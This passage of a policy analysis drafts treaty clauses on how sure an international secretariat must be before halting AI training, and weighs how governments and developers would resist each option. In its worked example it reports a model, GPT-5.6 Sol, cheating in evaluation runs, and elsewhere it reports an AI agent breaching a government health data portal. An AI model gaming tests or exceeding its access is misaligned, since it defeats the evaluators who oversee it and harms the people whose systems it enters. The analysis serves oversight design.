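> 8. The Secretariat shall decide whether to order a general halt before the 60-day suspension ends. If it misses this deadline, the suspension continues for 30 more days and then ends. Delay that the developer caused does not count towards either period.

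METR allows one to two weeks for a time-horizon evaluation, so 60 days leaves room for a few rounds of testing. A trial with human novices could easily take longer, so negotiators might have to allow more time for biological thresholds. A missed deadline leads only to the milder default suggested earlier, so neither the developer nor its rivals would gain much from delay.

> 9. A developer or Party may ask the Review Panel within 30 days to cancel a finding. The Panel shall cancel it only if the Secretariat departed from Annex A, left out a registered result or miscalculated the probability, and the error could have changed the outcome. The finding remains in force until the Panel decides, which it shall do within 30 days.

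The narrow list of errors sets the standard of review, which the Rome Statute left open in the Bemba case. The condition that the error "could have changed the outcome" resembles the anti-doping rule that a laboratory's mistake matters only if it could reasonably have caused the positive result.

The drawback is that the Panel could do nothing about a flawed test if the Secretariat had followed the protocol, even if the system turned out to have been trained on the answers. A drafter worried about this could add contaminated tests to the list of errors.

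> 10. The Council may amend the annexes by a two-thirds vote of all its members, after the Secretariat has run the old and new tests on the same systems. No amendment applies to a system that the Secretariat has already selected for testing. The Parties shall review the percentages in this Article every three years and may change them only by amending the treaty.

The MIRI draft makes a similar division. Its technical body can update most definitions, subject to a veto, but fundamental changes need a formal amendment. A review conference meets every three years. The tests belong in an annex because they go out of date within months, while the percentages belong in the treaty so that nobody can change them quickly when a powerful government is waiting for a decision.

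The MIRI draft also lets the head of the technical body change computing limits immediately, for thirty days, if waiting would create a security risk. A drafter could copy this power for the computing threshold that determines which systems evaluators test. Extending it to the scoring rules would be dangerous, because an official who had seen a system's results could declare an emergency and change the rule used to judge that system.

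### A single fixed standard

Negotiators who find ten paragraphs and three percentages too many could keep the rules on tests, deadlines and review, and replace the provisions on suspension, halt and breach with this one.

> If the Secretariat finds it more likely than not (a probability above 50%) that an AI system has crossed a threshold in Annex A, each Party shall halt all training above 10²⁶ operations on its territory for 200 days. The same standard applies to every other finding under this Article, including a finding that a Party has broken the halt.

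This version is better when tests are so precise that the probability of a system having an ability is nearly always close to 0% or 100%. A separate tier at 25% would then seldom matter. Tests of some cyber abilities may be nearly this precise, since a system either breaks into the test network or does not. A single standard is also easier for a new Secretariat to apply consistently, and it removes any argument about which tier a measure belongs to.

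Its main weakness is the jump from no action at 49% to a halt of the whole industry at 51%. Also, a government that accepts a 50% standard for a technical finding might not accept it for an accusation that it broke a treaty.

### A bounded gravity scale

The other alternative replaces the provisions on suspension and the general halt. It lets the Secretariat ask for different degrees of certainty for different abilities, within limits.

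> For each threshold in Annex A, the Secretariat shall choose the probability that it requires before ordering a general halt. The figure shall be no lower than 25% and no higher than 75%. The greater the harm that the ability could cause, the lower the figure shall be. The Secretariat shall disregard the cost of a halt and any accusation that a finding might imply. It shall publish the figure, with reasons, before it selects any system for testing. If it publishes no figure, 50% applies.

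The World Anti-Doping Code also adjusts the standard between two limits, but it raises the standard as the allegation becomes more serious. A trigger finding is not an accusation, so the treaty can lower the standard as the danger increases, and its lower limit can be below the balance of probabilities, the limit that protects athletes under the Code. The clause has to state that greater danger lowers the standard, because a lawyer who knows the genocide cases would otherwise assume that it raises it.

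The parties will have taken the cost of a halt into account when they negotiated the two limits, so the instruction to disregard it is less unreasonable than it may look.

This alternative is better when the annex covers abilities with very different dangers. In the invented trial with novices, the weakest result left a 38% chance that the system had crossed the biological threshold. If the Secretariat had chosen 25% for that ability, the scale would require a general halt, while the tiered clause would suspend only the tested system and the single standard would require no action. A government that fears pandemics might well prefer the scale.

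The scale would also suit abilities that nobody foresaw, because the Secretariat could choose a figure when the Council added a new threshold. But this works only if the Secretariat can resist pressure when it chooses. A government that knew its companies were about to acquire an ability would lobby for 75%, even though the Secretariat had not yet selected a system. A new body with insecure staff would be better off with fixed figures.

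### The 16-hour trigger under each text

Suppose Annex A lists a 50% time horizon of more than 16 hours as a threshold. Because a long horizon is only a sign of danger, the Secretariat might set the standard of proof at 75% under the gravity scale. The table applies the three texts to results from the worked example. All the probabilities come from the same rough method and don't include any other evidence the Secretariat would weigh.

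| Result | Chance that the horizon exceeds 16 hours | Tiered clause | Single standard | Gravity scale at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure (11.3 hours) | 30% | Sol suspended | No measure | No measure |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (about 12 hours) | 37% | Opus 4.6 suspended | No measure | No measure |
| Sol, cheating as failure, with the largest correction for human times (16.6 hours) | 54% | General halt | General halt | No measure |
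| Sol, cheating runs discarded (71 hours) | 96% | General halt | General halt | General halt |

With uncertainty like Sol's, the tiered clause would suspend a system from a measured horizon of about 10.4 hours and order a general halt from 16. The single standard would order only the general halt, also from 16 hours. The gravity scale would not trigger until the measured horizon reached about 21 hours, so it could not work with the tasks METR was using in June.

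If the Secretariat chose 50% instead, the scale would give the same results as the single standard. At 25%, the scale would require a general halt for every result in the table, including the one that left only a 30% chance that Sol had crossed the threshold. So the Secretariat's choice within its limits matters as much as the choice between the three texts.

The scoring rule matters more than either, since discarding Sol's cheating runs changes the result under all three texts. Annex A would have to specify the rule before anyone tested Sol. It could, for example, count cheating as failure in the main score and require a second test, under closer supervision, for any system that cheated in more than a set share of its runs.

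Under the tiered clause, Sol's suspension would allow time for that second test. If evaluators used longer tasks, closed the loopholes and measured a horizon of 13 hours, with a 95% interval from 10 to 17, the chance that Sol's horizon exceeded 16 hours would fall to about 6%, and its developer could resume work. If they measured 18 hours, with an interval from 14 to 23, the chance would be about 82% and the general halt would begin. The single standard has no suspension, so Sol's training would continue until the second test was complete, even if Sol had already crossed the threshold.

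## Which parties would resist each choice

No government appears to have said publicly how sure anyone should be before a capability trigger halts AI training, so a drafter has to infer each party's position from what it wanted in earlier arms-control talks, what it has said about AI, and what it would lose from a halt.

### Votes to start and votes to stop

Governments negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in Geneva between January 1994 and August 1996. The United States and most of its allies wanted an on-site inspection to go ahead on request unless the Executive Council voted to stop it, a design diplomats called "red light". China, Pakistan and several other states wanted a "green light" design, in which no inspection could start until the Council had voted in favour.

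The Western governments were worried about delay. Aftershocks from an underground explosion die away within weeks, and xenon-133, a radioactive gas that can leak to the surface, loses half its activity about every five days. After a month of argument in the Council, only about 2% of that activity would be left. China was more worried about bad-faith requests. A rival could claim to suspect a test to look around a military site, so China wanted two thirds of the Council to approve each inspection.

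In June 1996 the chairman of the talks, the Dutch ambassador Jaap Ramaker, proposed a simple majority, or 26 of the Council's 51 members. Two thirds would have been 34. In August the United States and China settled on 30, halfway between the two, and the treaty uses that number. It looks like a compromise between two governments that reflects no particular view of how strong the evidence of an explosion should be.

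The two sides also argued about what could count as evidence. The United States wanted to support its requests with satellite images and other information that governments collect themselves. China and Pakistan objected that few states could gather such information and that the others could not check it. The treaty allows it if states obtain it consistently with international law. When China signed, it declared that it opposed the use of espionage to infringe its sovereignty. China would probably want to limit the "other evidence" that the model clause lets the Secretariat weigh, since this could include a leaked test result, which might be the best early sign that a rival's AI system has crossed a threshold.

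The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty required 30 votes to approve an inspection. This rule satisfied China, but some opponents in the United States argued that it would make inspections too hard to get. The US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999.

### The American retreat from "anywhere, anytime"

In April 1984 Vice President George H. W. Bush presented an American draft of a chemical weapons ban that would let any party inspect another's military or government-owned sites at short notice, with no right of refusal. Moscow objected that this would open almost every Soviet factory to inspection, since the state owned them, while private American plants would be less exposed. Some officials in Washington reportedly supported the offer because they expected Moscow to reject it.

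In August 1987 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, accepted mandatory inspections with no right of refusal. American military and intelligence agencies now faced the prospect of foreign inspectors at secret aircraft plants, and chemical companies feared losing trade secrets. By July 1991 the United States, together with Australia, Britain and Japan, was proposing a weaker version that let the inspected state restrict what inspectors saw.

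The Chemical Weapons Convention adopted a system called managed access. The host government can cover sensitive equipment and negotiate which rooms inspectors enter, but it must let them inside the site within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. A 1998 American law goes further and lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security.

The United States favoured easy inspections when it was thinking about inspecting the Soviet Union, but became more cautious once it had to consider being inspected itself. If governments think about AI in the same way, each will ask whose training a standard of proof would stop first.

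### What Washington and Beijing have said

AP reported that Donald Trump vowed in September 2026 never to "stifle" AI. On 29 September he and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and does not require any company to stop training because of an auditor's finding.

Trump objects partly to international control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI.) His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

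Trump also objects to the cost. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reported that after meeting the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, he said he was open to "reasonable" regulation, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". A general halt would be expensive for American companies, and an international secretariat would order it. These statements suggest that his administration would resist almost any automatic halt, especially one with a low standard of proof.

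Xi has consistently asked for safeguards. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that he urged them at the White House in September while Trump resisted new curbs. In Shenzhen he called for coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to the state-run Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China asked governments to respect one another's sovereignty, opposed exclusive blocs, and supported UN talks on an international institution to govern AI.

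None of this commits China to a halt, since a government can keep a system under human control while training a more powerful one. China also stresses sovereignty and may not want foreign evaluators in its laboratories. This and its record in the test-ban talks suggest that China would accept a UN body in principle but make it hard for that body to act without a large majority.

The United States, China and Russia are unlikely to let judges set the standard of proof if the treaty leaves it out. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if the states involved have consented, and none of the three has a general consent in force. The United States withdrew its consent in the 1980s, after Nicaragua sued it. When Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in November, their joint statement addressed the jurisdiction of international courts, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing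 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). These governments might therefore reject a treaty that left the standard to the Court because they object to the Court's jurisdiction, before anyone discussed the standard.

### The incident channel

In September Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The channel works like a small trigger clause, since each government would have to call the other once an incident had occurred. But Stan notes that the White House fact sheet does not define an incident, and Berkowitz (2026) adds in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what notice each side would owe.

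Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents and then agree on a threshold for telling the other side. He thought a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

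A threshold would still not settle how sure a government must be. Suppose a hospital network in Shanghai fails, and American investigators think it 60% likely that an American company's AI agent was responsible and 40% likely that criminals were. Washington would have to call Beijing under a balance of probabilities but could wait under a "convincing evidence" standard. The two governments could probably leave the standard of proof unspecified here, because a phone call is a small burden, but they would find that much harder in a clause that stopped an industry.

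Before the November meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to share methods for pre-release testing of advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A treaty's annex on testing would need such shared methods.

The results were more limited. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump was still warning on the day of the meeting that regulation could hamper innovation. The next day he announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of their content, timing or application.

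Bessent also said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to VOA, no written statement from the talks included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how it would check compliance. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said the race between the two countries would continue unchanged.

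A fourth meeting was due in December, but Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the September results might be close to the most that US-China relations would allow. Trump went from rejecting regulation to announcing guardrails within two days, which suggests that his position is less fixed than his speeches imply, at least when he is negotiating only with China.

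### Europe and states without frontier developers

In its AI Act, the European Union has already chosen a rule that works against developers when the evidence is unclear. It has also argued for acting on incomplete evidence in trade, invoking the precautionary principle before the World Trade Organization to defend its ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. The United States denied that any such principle bound states. The judges ruled in 1998 that precaution did not excuse the lack of a proper risk assessment.

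Few European companies train models at the largest scale, so a general halt would harm Europe less than it would harm the United States. The EU would therefore probably support a low standard of proof for tests and suspensions and mainly resist a very high one. Its support might weaken if a European company reached the frontier.

Most other states have no frontier developer, and many have asked for access to the technology. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity, with more than 140 sponsors. These states could also be harmed by a dangerous system built elsewhere. VOA reports that Australia has said an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. States without frontier developers would presumably want halts to be easy to trigger, as long as a halt did not keep useful systems from them for years, and they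 would object to a council in which the two leading countries held vetoes.

### Developers and campaigners for a halt

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which calls for outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to embedding evaluators without waiting for others. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that companies need to pace the frontier and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators.

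Embedded evaluators could collect much of the evidence a secretariat would need, but a company that invites them can set the terms of their work, and neither commitment specifies what finding would oblige the company to stop. Judging from their interests, the two executives would probably accept compulsory testing but resist a low standard of proof that let a foreign body stop their largest training runs. Neither has confirmed this, and it doesn't mean they would oppose every halt.

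Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. He pointed to Meta's own decision to delay a model over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat. A company that trusts its own judgement this way would probably prefer a treaty with no trigger, or one with a very high standard of proof. But Meta's leaders may not agree on this. Its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote in an essay published in November that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a system 1,000 times smarter than people, as VOA reported.

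Campaigners for a halt object to waiting for a capability to appear before acting. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), Aaron Scher, who helped write the MIRI draft, compares AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog. He would brake now because nobody knows where the edge is. A trigger clause assumes that evaluators can recognise the danger in time, and a high standard of proof requires them to have clear evidence of it. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US Congress, also wants a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, and says that this "can't wait until 2027".

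Scher expects states to use their intelligence services to find secret projects and to pass the results to the treaty's monitoring body. China resisted a similar role for national intelligence in the test-ban talks. By Scher's figures, the market for the chemicals banned under the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, was worth about $10 billion, while the chip maker Nvidia alone had a stock market value of $4 trillion. The size of a market and the value of a company aren't directly comparable, but opposition from the AI industry would clearly have far more money behind it.

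### Likely resistance to each option

All the entries in this table are inferences from the parties' records, statements and interests. A "low" standard means roughly 25% certainty and a "high" one roughly 90%.

| Party | Silence | Low fixed standard | High fixed standard | Tiered standard | Voting rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Moderate: a foreign body could choose the standard | Strong: its companies would bear much of the cost | Weak: halts would be rare | Moderate: it would dislike the low first tier | Strong without a veto, weak with one |
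| China | Moderate: it may not control the body that chooses | Moderate: a halt could help it catch up or keep it behind | Weak: foreigners could rarely stop its training | Moderate: the early steps would expose its laboratories | Weak if a halt needs a large majority |
| European Union | Moderate: its own law spells out who must prove what | Weak: few of its companies would have to stop | Strong: dangerous foreign systems could continue | Weak: it resembles the EU's own approach | Moderate: its members might vote differently |
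| States without frontier developers | Moderate: richer states can afford longer disputes | Weak, unless halts delay useful systems | Strong: they face the danger and cannot run the tests | Weak: early testing would warn them | Strong if the leading powers have vetoes |
| Frontier developers | Moderate: they could not plan around it | Strong: a false alarm could stop their largest runs | Weak: they could usually continue | Moderate: a suspension would affect one company alone | Strong: rivals' governments could vote to stop them |
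| Campaigners for a halt | Strong: a dispute would let training continue | Moderate: training could still go on until a finding | Strong: proof might come too late | Moderate: they might accept it as second best | Strong if one state can block a halt |

No party is rated as strongly resisting the tiered standard, but this may make the standard look more acceptable than it is. A government with only a moderate objection to a clause can still refuse to sign, especially if it also dislikes the accompanying inspections. The ratings also assume that all parties expect the current ranking in the AI race to last.

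### A leader and a follower

The United States leads in AI, and Bessent says it "must stay ahead". McGuire thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up. The two countries' relative positions could change, and their preferences about the standard of proof would probably change too.

The earlier formula gave a standard of 25% when a needless halt cost $10 billion and a missed trigger cost $30 billion. A leader would also lose some of its lead during a halt. If it valued that loss at $20 billion, a needless halt would cost it $30 billion, and it would want a standard of 50%. A follower that could use the halt to catch up might value that chance at $8 billion. A needless halt would then cost it only $2 billion on net, and it would accept a standard of about 6%.

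But a follower cannot always catch up during a halt. The model clause stops training above 10²⁶ operations and lets the leader keep using most systems it has already trained. If the computing power needed for a given ability falls by two thirds a year, as in the estimate mentioned earlier, it would fall by about 45% over a 200-day halt. A run just under the limit at the end could then achieve what took about 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations at the start. If the leader had trained its best system with twice the limit, the follower could nearly match it. If the leader had used ten times the limit, the follower would remain far behind. If being held that far behind cost the follower another $10 billion, a needless halt would cost it $20 billion in total, and it would want a 40% standard.

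China's position would depend on how far behind it is. Bessent says it is probably many years behind in making chips, which would make a halt look like a trap. If McGuire is closer to the truth, a halt might look like an opportunity.

The test-ban talks included both kinds of follower. China carried out its last nuclear test on 29 July 1996, shortly before it settled the inspection vote with the United States. By then it had completed the tests it wanted. India had tested only once, in 1974, and complained that the treaty would let the nuclear powers keep their arsenals. It blocked agreement in Geneva, so other governments had to take the text to the UN General Assembly to adopt it. The treaty still cannot enter into force without India's ratification. A follower that expects a halt to keep it behind may oppose the whole treaty, whatever standard of proof the text contains.

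If China took the lead in AI, it would probably object to a low standard as strongly as the United States does now. The United States might then find a low standard more attractive, but it would still dislike international control. China would probably still want to require a large majority for any halt. In 1996 it was well behind the United States in nuclear testing but wanted inspections to be hard to approve, because it expected to be a target. Objections to who decides seem less likely to change when the lead changes than objections to how much proof is enough.

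The gap between leader and follower also depends on the danger. Scher argues that a superintelligence its makers could not control would destroy everyone, including the country that built it, so nobody would gain from building it first. Suppose governments accepted this for one threshold and put the cost of a missed trigger at $1 trillion.

| Government | Cost of a needless halt | Preferred standard if a missed trigger costs $30 billion | Preferred standard if it costs $1 trillion |
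|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | $30 billion | 50% | 2.9% |
| Follower that can catch up | $2 billion | 6% | 0.2% |
| Follower frozen behind | $20 billion | 40% | 2% |

All three would then want a halt on very slight evidence. Negotiators might find it easier to agree on a low standard for an ability that every government fears than on one standard for the whole annex. But this depends on shared beliefs about the danger, and Trump, who calls the technology "almost completely good", does not seem to see the danger as Scher does.
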